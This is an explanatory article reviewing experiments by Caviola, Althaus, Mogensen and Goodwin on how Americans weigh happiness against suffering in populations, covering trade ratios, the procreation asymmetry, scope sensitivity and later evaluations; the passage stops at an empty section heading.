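# How people weigh suffering against happiness in populations: the findings of Geoffrey Goodwin and his co-authors

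## The question, the authors and what was known before

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021) report nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first three, participants in the United States wanted, on average, about 1.5 to 3 happy people for every unhappy one before they judged a population better than no population at all. In two of the others, the researchers were surprised to find that people thought adding one happy person to a world was about as good as adding one unhappy person was bad.

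The experiments belong to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in how many people exist, who they are and how well they live. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the field its present shape in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Its questions arise in decisions that affect who will live, such as whether to have a child, what a government should do about population growth and how much to spend on lowering the risk of human extinction. Philosophers who write about these questions rely heavily on intuition, usually their own. Before these experiments, psychologists had done little research on what other people think.

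### Weighing suffering against happiness

Caviola and colleagues begin by asking whether a world has improved over forty years. At the start, it has 2.5 billion people, of whom 1.5 billion live unhappy lives and 1 billion live happy ones. At the end, it has 5 billion people, 2 billion of them unhappy and 3 billion happy. The numbers roughly follow the counts of people in and out of extreme poverty in 1950 and 1990, though the authors add that poor people aren't necessarily unhappy and other people aren't necessarily happy.

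Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering of equal intensity the same weight and subtract one from the other. If the happiness and suffering in all these lives are equally intense, the world has improved, because it has gone from having half a billion more unhappy than happy people to having one billion more happy than unhappy people. Strict negative utilitarians consider only total suffering. For them the world has become worse, because it has half a billion more unhappy people, and the 2 billion extra happy people make no difference.

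Many views fall between these positions. Suppose that an unhappy life weighs *k* times as much as a happy one. In billions of happy lives, the earlier world is then worth 1 − 1.5*k* and the later one 3 − 2*k*, so the later world is better whenever *k* is below 4. Someone who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness agrees with the classical utilitarian that things got better, from −3.5 to −3, but also thinks the later world is worse than an empty one, since 3 − 2*k* is positive only when *k* is below 1.5. The measured ratio of 1.5 to 3 concerns whether a population is better than none, not whether one population is better than another.

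The position in between, the weak asymmetry, is that suffering counts for more than equally intense happiness, though enough happiness can outweigh it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a definition that the website Socrethics reproduces, describes an exchange rate between the two, or perhaps some nonlinear function. Knutsson (2016) doubts that the contrast with classical utilitarianism is as clear as it sounds. Unless happiness and suffering are facts that can be measured on a single ratio scale, it is not obvious what "equal weight" means. This makes experiments hard to interpret, because a participant who asks for three happy people per unhappy one may be giving suffering extra weight or may be picturing suffering that is more intense than the happiness.

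### Creating people

Two other claims sound like the weak asymmetry and are logically separate from it. Both are about bringing new people into existence.

Jan Narveson later said the main point of his first paper on population, from 1967, was that utilitarianism commits one to making people happy but not to making happy people. In a 1973 article he wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Philosophers now call the second half of this sentence the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse. John Broome illustrates its appeal with a couple whose own interests are finely balanced and who decide against having a child for some unimportant reason. Few people would say that they do anything wrong, but one can agree and still think that the world would have been better with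 the child in it. Broome came to reject the intuition, and *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) defends it against his criticisms.

The intuition of neutrality does not cover miserable lives. The procreation asymmetry is the view that adding an unhappy person is bad, while adding a happy person is neutral. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named it "the Asymmetry". In his version, there is a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would be worse than no life at all, but "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to create a person because their life would be worth living. With the words in brackets, the claim comes close to the weak asymmetry applied to new people. Many later philosophers leave those words out, so that happiness in a new life counts for nothing.

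McMahan also showed why the claim is hard to defend. Narveson held that conceiving a child cannot make that child better or worse off. This explains why nobody has a duty to create a happy child, but it also removes the objection to creating a miserable one. Narveson could reply that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone with a complaint, and that a miserable child has a complaint while a happy child who was never conceived does not exist to have one. That reply works only if being conceived can harm a person, which Narveson had denied. Frick's dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), defends the procreation asymmetry, while Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, finds none of the defences successful and concludes that there is about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

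A person can hold the weak asymmetry and reject both claims about creation, by thinking that adding a happy person is good and that adding an equally unhappy one is bad by a somewhat larger amount. A person can also accept the procreation asymmetry without being a strict negative utilitarian, because it allows that making existing people happier is good. Some philosophers have argued that the procreation asymmetry makes human extinction desirable, because future misery would count against humanity continuing and future happiness would not count in favour. Andreas Mogensen, one of Goodwin's three co-authors on the experiments, replies in *Do not go gentle* that this argument misunderstands the kind of neutrality involved.

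### Totals, averages, outcomes and acts

However much weight suffering gets, a theory must also say how to combine many lives into one verdict. Totalists rank populations by the sum of welfare and averagists by welfare per person. If ten people are extremely unhappy, adding an eleventh who is very slightly less unhappy raises the average, so an averagist must call this an improvement. Most philosophers reject averagism because of cases like this. Totalists must accept what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. As Greaves and Ord explain it, for any population, however large and however well off, some far larger population would be better, even though none of its members had a life more than barely worth living. No theory avoids all such results. Greaves (2017) reports in *Population axiology* that a series of proofs shows no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition on various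 lists of attractive ones. It would therefore be unfair to expect the participants in an experiment to have intuitions that are all consistent.

Caviola and colleagues wanted axiological judgments, which are about which state of the world is better, rather than judgments about which act is right. These two kinds of judgment can also differ outside population ethics. Most people would think it better if one person suffered instead of five, but many of them would still think it wrong to push someone off a footbridge to bring that about. Similarly, a person might think a world better for containing one more happy child but deny that anybody has a duty to have that child. McMahan's version of the procreation asymmetry concerns reasons for acting, whereas Mogensen states it as a claim about outcomes, so evidence about how people rank outcomes bears directly on Mogensen's version and only indirectly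 on McMahan's.

### The authors and their funding

According to the paper's credit statement, Lucius Caviola, then a psychologist at Harvard, conceived the project and wrote the first draft. Caviola and David Althaus collected and analysed the data, and all four authors planned the studies, interpreted the results and wrote the paper. Mogensen was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Geoffrey Goodwin is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who works on moral psychology, social cognition and reasoning, and he had previously studied how people value lives. In *Valuing different human lives*, Goodwin and Landy (2014) found that people regard individuals as more equal in their right not to be killed than in their claim to be saved, and that people often put older children ahead of younger ones. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, reports that people most favoured children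 aged nine to 12.

Effective Altruism Funds and the Center on Long-Term Risk paid for the research. Althaus worked at the Center at the time and had already written about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), which the Center studies. A funder and one author thus had an interest in how much weight people give to suffering. However, the authors preregistered their main hypotheses for the three ratio experiments and have put the data, analysis code and materials for all nine experiments online.

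### Earlier evidence

The obvious reason to expect an asymmetry was negativity bias. In their 2001 review, *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, Rozin and Royzman define it as the principle that in most situations negative events are more salient and potent than positive ones, and dominate when the two combine. They allow for exceptions such as memory, which in their reading of the literature tends to favour the positive.

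One form of the bias, negative potency, means that a bad event has more effect than an objectively equal good one, as when losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. Another form, negativity dominance, is the bias that remains after correcting for this difference. For example, if losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good, people show negativity dominance when they still judge the two together as bad overall. A population with both happy and unhappy people also combines good and bad, so either form could lead people to demand more happy members than unhappy ones.

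The evidence on moral judgment was thinner and mixed. Caviola and colleagues cite older work in which people judged someone who had done two highly immoral acts to be immoral, even when that person had also done many more highly moral ones. But they also cite a 2018 experiment by Tappin and Capraro in which people playing a game about dividing money wanted to do good as strongly as they wanted to avoid doing bad.

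Rozin and Royzman came closest to measuring the trade-off itself, with what they call informal data from 14 college students. They asked the students to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, pressing it would also give another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure; in the other, it would give ten people one minute each. Every student declined to press it. The researchers then asked how many minutes of pleasure, or how many people, it would take to change their minds. The lowest answer for minutes was 800, and all but one of the students said that no number of people would be enough.

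Ratios of 800 to 1 and 3 to 1 are so far apart that they can hardly be estimates of the same thing. Caviola and colleagues point out that the sample was a particular size and that the students were reporting what they would do, not which state of the world is better. The second point seems more important. Pressing the button means hurting one person to please somebody else, and a student who refuses, however much pleasure it would bring, may be following a rule against that. The same student could still think that a world with one minute of pain and a great many minutes of pleasure is good.

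There was one proper study on the creation of new people. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and described a couple who had two children and were deciding whether to conceive a third. Participants read a list of possible facts and said whether each counted morally for having the child, against it, or not at all. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that it would have an especially bad one, full of pain. A second version, with different participants, kept only these two facts and used a nine-point scale.

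| Which fact is morally relevant? | First version (232 people) | Second version (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the good life and the bad life | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the bad life (strict procreation asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the good life | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

About one participant in seven held the procreation asymmetry in its strict form, although McMahan had written that common sense approves of it. Spears could not show statistically that this view was more common than the view that neither fact matters. In the first version, the order of the list also affected the answers. About 80% called both facts relevant when the bad life came first, and about 68% did when the good life came first. The order mattered mainly to people who scored low on a short test of whether they check their first, intuitive answer.

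These percentages don't measure how much weight participants gave each fact. A participant who thinks a child's suffering ten times as important as its happiness will call both facts relevant and be counted in the top row with the classical utilitarians. Caviola and colleagues make this objection, and Spears had also noticed the possibility. In a further experiment, 426 people each learned where the child's life would fall on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. With each step up, the share who counted this fact in favour of having the child rose by about 5 percentage points, and the share who counted it against fell by nearly 9. The difference could reflect a weak asymmetry, but it could also arise because participants may not have read the ladder's steps as equal, and Spears does not treat it as definite evidence.

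In a 2017 study described by Caviola and colleagues, Spears also asked whether it is better for 10 billion people or for "many more" to exist at a given quality of life. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. Only 35% preferred the larger one when the lives were good, and 46% when they were excellent. These results appear to show a marked asymmetry, but the question did not specify a number for "many more", and some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, which would be a reason to prefer the smaller population however happy people were.

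## How strong the asymmetry was

Spears's participants had to compare 10 billion people with "many more", whereas Caviola and colleagues asked for a number. In Studies 1a, 1b and 1c, participants imagined a world in which some people are happy and the rest are unhappy, and wrote down what percentage of each the world would need to be "overall positive rather than negative". The researchers explained that this meant it would be better for the world to exist than not. They recruited all the participants, who were Americans, through Mechanical Turk and paid them 35 cents each.

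The required share is the percentage of happy people that a participant asks for. The trade ratio is that share divided by the percentage who are unhappy. A required share of 60% leaves 40% unhappy, so the trade ratio is 1.5 to 1. Required shares of 75%, 90% and 99% give ratios of 3 to 1, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. A classical utilitarian who thinks happiness and suffering are equally intense should ask for just over half, such as 51%.

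The ratio rises steeply as the share nears 100%, so a ratio computed from the mean share differs from the mean of participants' own ratios. If one participant answers 50% and another 90%, their mean share is 70%, which gives a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Their own ratios are 1 and 9, which average 5. A participant who answers 100% has no finite ratio. The familiar figure of 1.5 to 3 comes from mean shares, so it is lower than the mean of the participants' own ratios. Medians avoid this problem because the participant with the median share also has the median ratio.

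### Torture and falling in love

Study 1a had 474 participants, after the researchers dropped 55 who failed a check question. In one version, the world contained 1,000 people. The happy ones constantly had extremely positive experiences, similar to falling in love, and the unhappy ones constantly had extremely negative experiences, similar to being tortured. In the other version, everybody had both kinds of experience in the same proportions, and participants gave the percentage of time that people would have to be happy.

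On average, participants required a 75.6% share of happiness for the divided population and 75.0% for the mixed lives, or about 3 to 1 in both. So they did not, on average, ask for more happiness when the joy and the torture fell to different people, as someone who thinks one person's joy can't make up for another's torture should. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may answer the question about a population by imagining a single life with the same mix.

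Women asked for more happiness than men did (78.4% against 72.4%, or 3.6 to 1 against 2.6 to 1), and liberals asked for more than conservatives. In the two later studies, the gap between women and men was smaller and could have been due to chance. How happy participants felt, at that moment or in general, made no difference. The researchers also asked whether participants would relive their worst day to have their happiest day again, and the more reluctant ones asked for slightly more happiness. The authors infer that how people weigh happiness and suffering for themselves affects their views about populations. They may be right, but the correlation was only −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in the answers.

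Study 1a is hard to interpret because its example of suffering was torture. Many people would say that an hour of torture is far more intense than an hour of falling in love. A classical utilitarian who thinks it three times as intense should answer 75%, which was the average answer. The authors accept that they can't use Study 1a to distinguish this person from someone who gives suffering three times the weight of equally intense happiness.

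### Putting the feelings on a scale

In Study 1b (356 participants), the researchers added a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (feeling neither good nor bad) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). Someone at +1 or −1 feels only slightly better or worse than neutral. Each participant read about one of four worlds, in which the happy people were either extremely or mildly happy and the unhappy people either extremely or mildly unhappy.

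The table gives the mean answers. Its last two columns, which are not in the paper, come from reading the scale literally, with an extreme feeling as 100 and a mild one as 1.

| World | Mean required share | Trade ratio | Share a classical utilitarian needs | Weight on suffering that fits the mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72.0% | 2.6 to 1 | just over 50% | 2.6 |
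| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 to 1 | just over 50% | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 to 1 | just over 99% | 0.05 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 to 1 | about 1% | 162 |

Caviola and colleagues predicted that people would ask for a larger share of happy people when happiness and suffering were both extreme than when both were mild. They based this on Rozin and Royzman's view that bad events become worse faster than good events become better as both grow stronger. The share was 64.6% when both feelings were mild and 72.0% when both were extreme. The difference was significant in an ordinary t-test (p = .004), but not after correction for comparing all four groups with one another (p = .06). They had registered this prediction in advance, so the uncorrected test is defensible. Still, the evidence is one comparison between two groups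 of fewer than a hundred people each, and they state the effect without this caveat in their general discussion.

The weights in the last column come from a simple calculation. Suppose a share *p* of people are happy at level *h*, the rest are unhappy at level −*s*, and suffering has weight *k*. Happiness and weighted suffering balance when *ph* = *k*(1 − *p*)*s*, so *k* is the trade ratio multiplied by *h*/*s*. With mild happiness and extreme suffering, *k* is 4.5 × 1/100, or about 0.05. With extreme happiness and mild suffering, *k* is 1.62 × 100, or 162.

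No single weight fits all four answers. Someone who gives suffering 2.6 times the weight of happiness should require 99.6% of people to be happy when the happiness is mild and the suffering extreme, but the mean answer was 82%. When the happiness is extreme and the suffering mild, the same person should require only 2.5%, but the mean answer was 62%. Taken at face value, these answers mean that participants thought a world good in which 18% of people suffer as badly as anyone can imagine and everyone else feels slightly better than neutral. They also wanted a clear majority in unimaginable bliss to make up for a minority who feel slightly worse than neutral.

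Perhaps participants did not take the numbers literally. The two answers for unequal intensities imply the same weight on suffering, about 2.7, if an extreme feeling is treated as only about 1.7 times as intense as a mild one, rather than 100 times. That weight is close to the 2.6 for two extremes, though still above the 1.8 for two mild feelings. On this reading, participants noticed the difference between mild and extreme but took little account of it. Some of them may not have been adding up happiness at all. Someone who thinks a world is worth having only if most of its people are glad to be alive will require a happy majority whatever the intensities are.

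Each participant saw only one of the four worlds, so these inconsistencies are between groups rather than within any one person's answers. Answers for the world with extreme happiness and mild suffering varied the most, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, so some may have been very low even though the mean was 62%.

Like Study 1a, Study 1b also left open whether participants thought of units of happiness and suffering as equally intense. The authors hoped that a symmetrical scale would suggest this, but they never told participants so. A person could accept the scale and still picture −100 as much further from neutral than +100.

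### Equal intensities

In Study 1c (278 participants), the researchers told participants that the good and bad experiences were exactly equally intense, and that anyone in this world who had an hour of each would consider the two hours together neutral. Participants also read that slightly more time with the good experiences would make the whole better than nothing, and slightly more with the bad ones would make it worse than nothing. All the feelings were mild this time, because the researchers thought equal intensity would be easier to imagine that way. They asked participants whether they accepted all this and excluded the four who did not.

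The mean required share was 61.8% for a population and 60.4% for a single life, or 1.6 and 1.5 to 1. Afterwards, 83% of participants said they had imagined the happiness and suffering as equally intense while answering. The rest were split almost evenly over which they had pictured as more intense, and excluding them did not change the result. This is much better evidence than Study 1a's that people give suffering extra weight, because it removes the most obvious alternative explanation, that participants imagined the suffering as more intense than the happiness.

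The feelings in Study 1c were mild as well as equal in intensity, so comparing it with Study 1a can't show how much of the 3 to 1 ratio in Study 1a came from imagining torture as more intense than love, and how much from a real difference in value. A better comparison is with the participants in Study 1b who read about mild happiness and mild suffering but weren't told that the two were equal. Their mean was 64.6%, compared with 61.8% in Study 1c, a difference small enough to be chance. The share of people who gave a symmetrical answer of 50% or 51% differed more, rising from 19.6% of those participants in Study 1b to 37.0% in Study 1c. Caviola and colleagues take this as some evidence that people in the earlier studies had pictured the suffering as more intense. No one has yet tested whether people give extra weight to extreme suffering when the happiness is equally extreme.

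The most common answer in Study 1c was 51%, both for populations and for single lives. If 37% of participants answered 50% or 51% and the overall mean was about 61%, the others must have averaged about 67%, or 2 to 1. So the mean ratio of about 1.5 to 1 comes from a large group who weighed happiness and suffering equally and a larger group, most of whom wanted considerably more happiness than suffering.

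The answers for a single life seem odd. Participants had accepted that the people in question would find a life slightly more than half happy better than nothing, yet on average they asked for 60% happiness. Goodwin and his co-authors reply that this is no contradiction, because a strict negative utilitarian would also call a life with 5% suffering bad even if the person living it was glad to be alive. That is logically right, but it means that many participants were overruling the people whose lives they were judging, and they may not have meant to. They may have wanted a comfortable margin before they called any life positive.

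### Changing the question

The authors write that the trade ratio "can also heavily depend on the framing of the question", but they give no figures for this in the paper. In one pilot study, they described a world of 1,000 people and asked the same question as before, but with a multiple in place of a percentage. Participants had to say how many times bigger the number of extremely happy people would have to be than the number of extremely unhappy people. The median answer was 8.5, which corresponds to about 89% happy people, whereas the usual wording produced a median of 3 to 4.

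Althaus has remarked that the intensity of the feelings, arguably the most important part of the thought experiment, changed the ratios much less than this change of wording did. The wording may have had this effect because percentages stop at 100 and make half an obvious place to start, while a multiple has no upper limit. The uncertainty from wording is much larger than the uncertainty from sampling. The standard deviations in the paper imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2.8:1 to 3.5:1 for the population in Study 1a and 1.5:1 to 1.8:1 for the one in Study 1c, both far below 8.5:1.

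In 2025, The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of research after publication, obtained two evaluations of the paper. One evaluator rated it highly and the other was moderately favourable (Bruers, Treich and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The first also complained that the authors had overlooked a possible explanation for seemingly contradictory results (Bruers, 2025, *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*).

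According to that explanation, which Reinstein quotes in an overview of the evaluations, the asymmetry could come from asking only when a world becomes positive. Bruers would also ask what percentages would make a world "overall negative". Suppose people who require 62% of a population to be happy before they call it positive would also require 62% to be unhappy before they call it negative. Worlds with between 38% and 62% happy people would then be neither, and happiness and suffering would have equal weight. The required share would mark one edge of this neutral zone and wouldn't measure the weight of suffering. This would also fit the symmetrical answers that the authors got when they asked about adding a person.

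Studies 1a to 1c don't rule this out. A participant with a neutral zone had to pick one of its edges, and a question about when a world is positive points to the upper one. The calculation from Study 1b doesn't settle the matter, because someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, but wants 2.7 times as much happiness as suffering before calling a world positive, gives the same answers as someone who gives suffering 2.7 times the weight. A fixed margin would not explain why people asked for more happiness when both feelings were extreme than when both were mild, but that difference had a p-value of .06 after correction.

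The wider evidence for negativity bias is a reason to doubt that answers to the reversed question would be an exact mirror image. Nobody seems to have tested this. Reinstein searched for later work that followed up the paper and found none, and the overview includes no reply from the authors. The three experiments show that Americans who answer the original question put the threshold for a positive world well above half, on average, but they don't show where the same people would put the threshold for a negative one.

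### Whose view the average is

The other evaluator, who is anonymous, thinks it a fallacy to turn an average of differing moral positions into a statement about what "people believe", because the average may be nobody's view. This is a fair criticism of some of the paper's sentences. According to the abstract, participants believed more happy than unhappy people were needed, though more than a third of those in Study 1c thought it was enough for half, or barely more than half, to be happy. But Caviola and colleagues do say that a substantial proportion of participants weighed happiness and suffering equally, and an average is still a fact about a group. Reinstein suggests reporting medians and showing the full distributions, which should be easy because the data are public.

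The same evaluator doubts that the answers are moral intuitions. In the abstract of The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), the evaluator argues that the studies are less valid because a utilitarian framework leaves out crucial dimensions of human flourishing. The longer comments that Reinstein quotes add that nobody has experience of choosing between populations, so participants may have reported social norms or whatever answer seemed appropriate. The evaluator notes that a distortion affecting every group equally would bias the levels but not the comparisons between groups. The trade ratio is a level, so this objection is more serious for the 3 to 1 ratio in Study 1a than for the finding that people asked for more happiness when the suffering was worse.

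The evaluator also notes that in Study 1b the researchers never checked whether participants accepted the happiness scale. In later studies they required people to accept their assumptions, which risks excluding those who reject the utilitarian way of thinking. This can hardly matter for Study 1c, since only four people refused.

Some readers have treated the ratio as a measured weight. Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, takes 2 as a rough average of the 1.5 to 3 range and applies it to a worldwide survey that asks people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. The mean score is about 5.3, slightly above the middle, but when the scores from 0 to 4 count double, the balance for the world becomes negative. Contestabile rightly calls this result provisional, because the upper figure of 3 comes from a comparison with torture, and few people who rate their lives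 at 4 are living through anything like that. If Bruers is right about the neutral zone, there is no factor of 2 to apply.

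## Where the asymmetry disappears and where it grows

The trade ratios come from questions about whole populations. Caviola and colleagues also asked about adding a single person. They expected participants to judge that adding an unhappy person was worse than adding a happy person was good, but the results did not support this.

### Adding one person

In Study 2a, 157 Americans imagined a world of one million people whose lives were all neutral, at 0 on the scale from −100 to +100. They rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). Each participant first rated adding another neutral person and then, in random order, adding a person at +100 and adding a person at −100.

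The mean rating was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy one. These are 1.06 points above the midpoint of 4 and 0.92 below it, and the difference between those two distances is not statistically significant (p = .22). Anyone who accepts the intuition of neutrality or the procreation asymmetry should rate the happy person at 4, but the mean was about a point higher.

In Study 2b, 369 people from Prolific, another online panel, rated either the happy person or the unhappy one. For about half of them, the world was empty beforehand, and for the rest it held 10 billion neutral people. The ratings were symmetrical in both worlds, though a new person made more difference in the empty one. The authors suggest that people were thinking about averages, since the first person in an empty world sets the average and one more among 10 billion hardly changes it. Fewer than 2% answered that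 the question made no sense or that they didn't know.

To explain the contrast with Studies 1a to 1c, the authors distinguish judging a change from judging a whole. Someone may think a happy addition is as good as an unhappy addition is bad, and still want a world to contain much more happiness than suffering. The authors call these views compatible, but they are compatible only if the value of an addition depends on who is already there. If 510 happy people and 490 equally unhappy ones were added to an empty world, and each happy addition counted for as much as each unhappy one, the result would be better than no world at all, which is what "positive" meant in Studies 1a to 1c. Participants did treat an empty world differently from a full one, so they may well think the value of an addition depends on the existing population. But nobody asked them about adding a person to a population in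 which, say, a third of the people were already suffering.

Bruers's neutral zone would also reconcile the two sets of answers. But in comments that Reinstein reproduces, Bruers expresses only weak confidence that people reject the procreation asymmetry. Bruers expects the answer to depend on which other populations are available to choose from, and thinks people may hold the asymmetry more strongly when it would help them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

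### How firm the symmetry is

The researchers preregistered neither study. The symmetry is also a null result, and a small study can produce one by missing a real difference. The anonymous evaluator for The Unjournal doubts the paper's null results for this reason. The objection is weak for Study 2a, where the happy person's rating was, if anything, further from the midpoint than the unhappy person's. The study's published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval in which the unhappy person's rating is at most about 0.1 points further out. The objection is stronger for the full world in Study 2b, where the confidence interval allows the unhappy person to have about one and a half times the effect of the happy one, roughly the ratio in Study 1c.

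A more serious problem is that both comparisons start from the midpoint of the scale. Participants thought that adding even a neutral person made the world slightly better, and the same evaluator has high confidence in this finding. If people like the idea of an extra person whatever that person's life is like, the happy person will look better and the unhappy person will look less bad.

The authors saw this possibility and entered the neutral ratings into their analysis as a covariate. This made no difference, and could hardly have made one, because a covariate corrects for differences between the groups being compared. In Study 2a the same people rated both additions, and in Study 2b the two groups rated the neutral person similarly. A simpler check is to measure how far the happy and unhappy ratings are from the neutral rating. The last two columns of this table, which are not in the paper,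 show these distances.

| World before the addition | Happy person | Neutral person | Unhappy person | Rise from neutral to happy | Fall from neutral to unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people (2a) | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Empty (2b) | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 | 1.39 | 1.87 |
| 10 billion neutral people (2b) | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

In all three worlds, the unhappy person now has 1.3 to 1.4 times the effect of the happy one. If the neutral ratings varied independently of the others, the gaps are about 2, 2.5 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the evidence is only suggestive. Points on a rating scale also aren't units of value. Still, the conflict with Study 1c, where the trade ratio was about 1.5 to 1, may be smaller than the authors thought.

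The means could also hide disagreement. An average of 5 for the happy person could mean that everyone answered 5, or that half the participants answered 4, in line with the procreation asymmetry, and half answered 6. Caviola and colleagues write that "most participants made symmetrical judgments", but they give no count, and in Study 2b no participant rated both the happy and the unhappy person.

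Participants in Study 2a may have considered a new person's effect on everybody else as well as that person's own life. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make Spears's survey invalid as evidence against the procreation asymmetry, and that people can misinterpret their own intuitions about it. The empty world in Study 2b removes the confounding effect on other people, and the ratings from the midpoint were symmetrical there too. However, some participants may have preferred any inhabitant to none.

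### Pressing a button

A large asymmetry did appear when the researchers asked about acts. Althaus has described a pilot study in which 101 people imagined a magical machine that could create a new adult. One group was told that the person would be very happy and live a life of bliss and joy, and another that the person would be very unhappy and live a life of suffering and misery. Participants rated how morally good or bad it would be to push the button that created this person, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). Creating the happy person scored 4.4, barely better than neutral, and creating the unhappy one scored 1.4. Anyone who saw only these figures would conclude that the procreation asymmetry had strong popular support.

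The researchers also asked about preventing the creation of such a person. Preventing a happy person scored 3.1 and preventing an unhappy one 5.5. Measured from the midpoint, the unhappy person had 1.7 times the effect of the happy one for prevention and 6.5 times for creation. The 6.5 comes from dividing by a very small number, but the contrast is still striking because both acts determine whether this person will exist. Participants may have thought that making a miserable person is wrong in itself, in addition to having a bad result. Althaus attributes the scores mainly to the machine, the button or both, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from any one such study.

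Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, reports another pilot from the paper's supplementary materials. The researchers asked 172 people to imagine a button that would create a new world containing 10 people who generally suffer, and to say how many generally happy people the world would also have to contain before they would push it. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each person who suffers.

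Unlike the question in Study 1a, this one asks for a number rather than a percentage, and the pilot that asked for a multiple had produced a median of 8.5 to 1 without any button. It also makes participants responsible for the suffering, as Rozin and Royzman's button would have done to the students who refused to press it. Caviola and colleagues think people demand more happiness when they have to act, but acknowledge that framing may explain part of the difference. They suggest that people might consider it forbidden to create an unhappy person and good, but not required, to create a happy one. That would be close to McMahan's version of the procreation asymmetry, which concerns reasons for acting.

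Vinding's alternative explanation is that people who imagine adding lives to our own world may be unable to ignore the effects on everyone else, and may find this easier when the new world is separate. If so, the 100 to 1 ratio would be closer to what people think of the lives themselves. But the empty world in Study 2b was also separate from ours, and no ratio close to 100 to 1 appeared there. The act seems the better explanation, although only an experiment that changed one feature at a time could settle it.

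### Larger civilisations

In Study 3a, 789 participants compared civilisations that differed tenfold in size. Both civilisations would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation or shortage of resources. One group read that everybody in them was happy, and the other that everybody was unhappy. Participants rated which they would prefer to come into existence, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). Afterwards, both groups answered the same questions about civilisations of neutral people.

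A strict averagist should have no preference, because the averages are equal. A totalist should prefer the larger happy civilisation and the smaller unhappy one, and on average participants did. The preference was stronger for unhappy populations, as the authors had predicted in their preregistration. They call this greater concern for the size of unhappy populations "asymmetric scope sensitivity".

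The first three columns of ratings below are from the paper. The last two columns, added here, show how far the happy and unhappy ratings are from the neutral one.

| Sizes compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy | Pull towards the larger happy population | Push away from the larger unhappy population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
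| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 | 0.23 | 1.16 |

The asymmetry seems to grow with population size when preferences are measured from the scale's midpoint of 4. With populations in the thousands, participants' preferences about happy and unhappy civilisations were about equally strong. With populations in the billions, they strongly preferred the smaller unhappy civilisation and also slightly preferred the smaller happy one. Vinding emphasises this growth because future populations could be vast.

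The neutral ratings suggest that the asymmetry may seem to grow because people dislike very large populations. Participants liked the larger neutral civilisation when it had 10,000 people and disliked it when it had 10 billion. Several mentioned overcrowding in their comments, though the instructions had ruled it out. This dislike lowers the ratings of larger happy and larger unhappy civilisations alike, so it looks like indifference to happiness in one group and concern about suffering in the other. After the neutral ratings are subtracted, the gap between the push and the pull is 1.14 points in the thousands, 1.07 in the millions and 0.93 in the billions, so the asymmetry remains at every size but no longer grows.

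The ratio of push to pull grows from 3.4 to 5.0. But the pull for populations in the billions is only 0.23 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the ratio there could be far from 5. Differences on a scale with fixed ends are also a crude measure, because a participant who has already answered 1 cannot express a stronger dislike.

The subtraction also assumes that feelings about size carry over in full to both happy and unhappy populations. Participants who preferred larger neutral civilisations tended to prefer larger happy ones too (a correlation of 0.70), but the link with their answers about unhappy civilisations was much weaker (0.29 in absolute value). If none of the feeling carried over to unhappy civilisations, the neutral ratings should be subtracted only from the happy ones. The gap then grows from 0.49 to 1.45 points, an increase still less than half as large as the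 one in the raw ratings. So a general dislike of very large populations probably explains most of the apparent growth, and may explain all of it.

The researchers tested population size again in Study 3c, where 461 participants chose between 1,000 people at +100 and a larger population at +50, or between the same populations at -100 and -50. As the larger population rose from 100,000 to a billion, answers moved towards the totalist choice by only 0.2 to 0.3 points for happy people and by 0.7 to 1 point for unhappy people. This fits asymmetric scope sensitivity, but the study had no neutral populations for comparison, so the result could also reflect a dislike of large populations. The researchers also acknowledge that Study 3a can't show whether participants gave suffering more weight or just pictured it as more intense than the happiness.

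### Adding misery to raise the average

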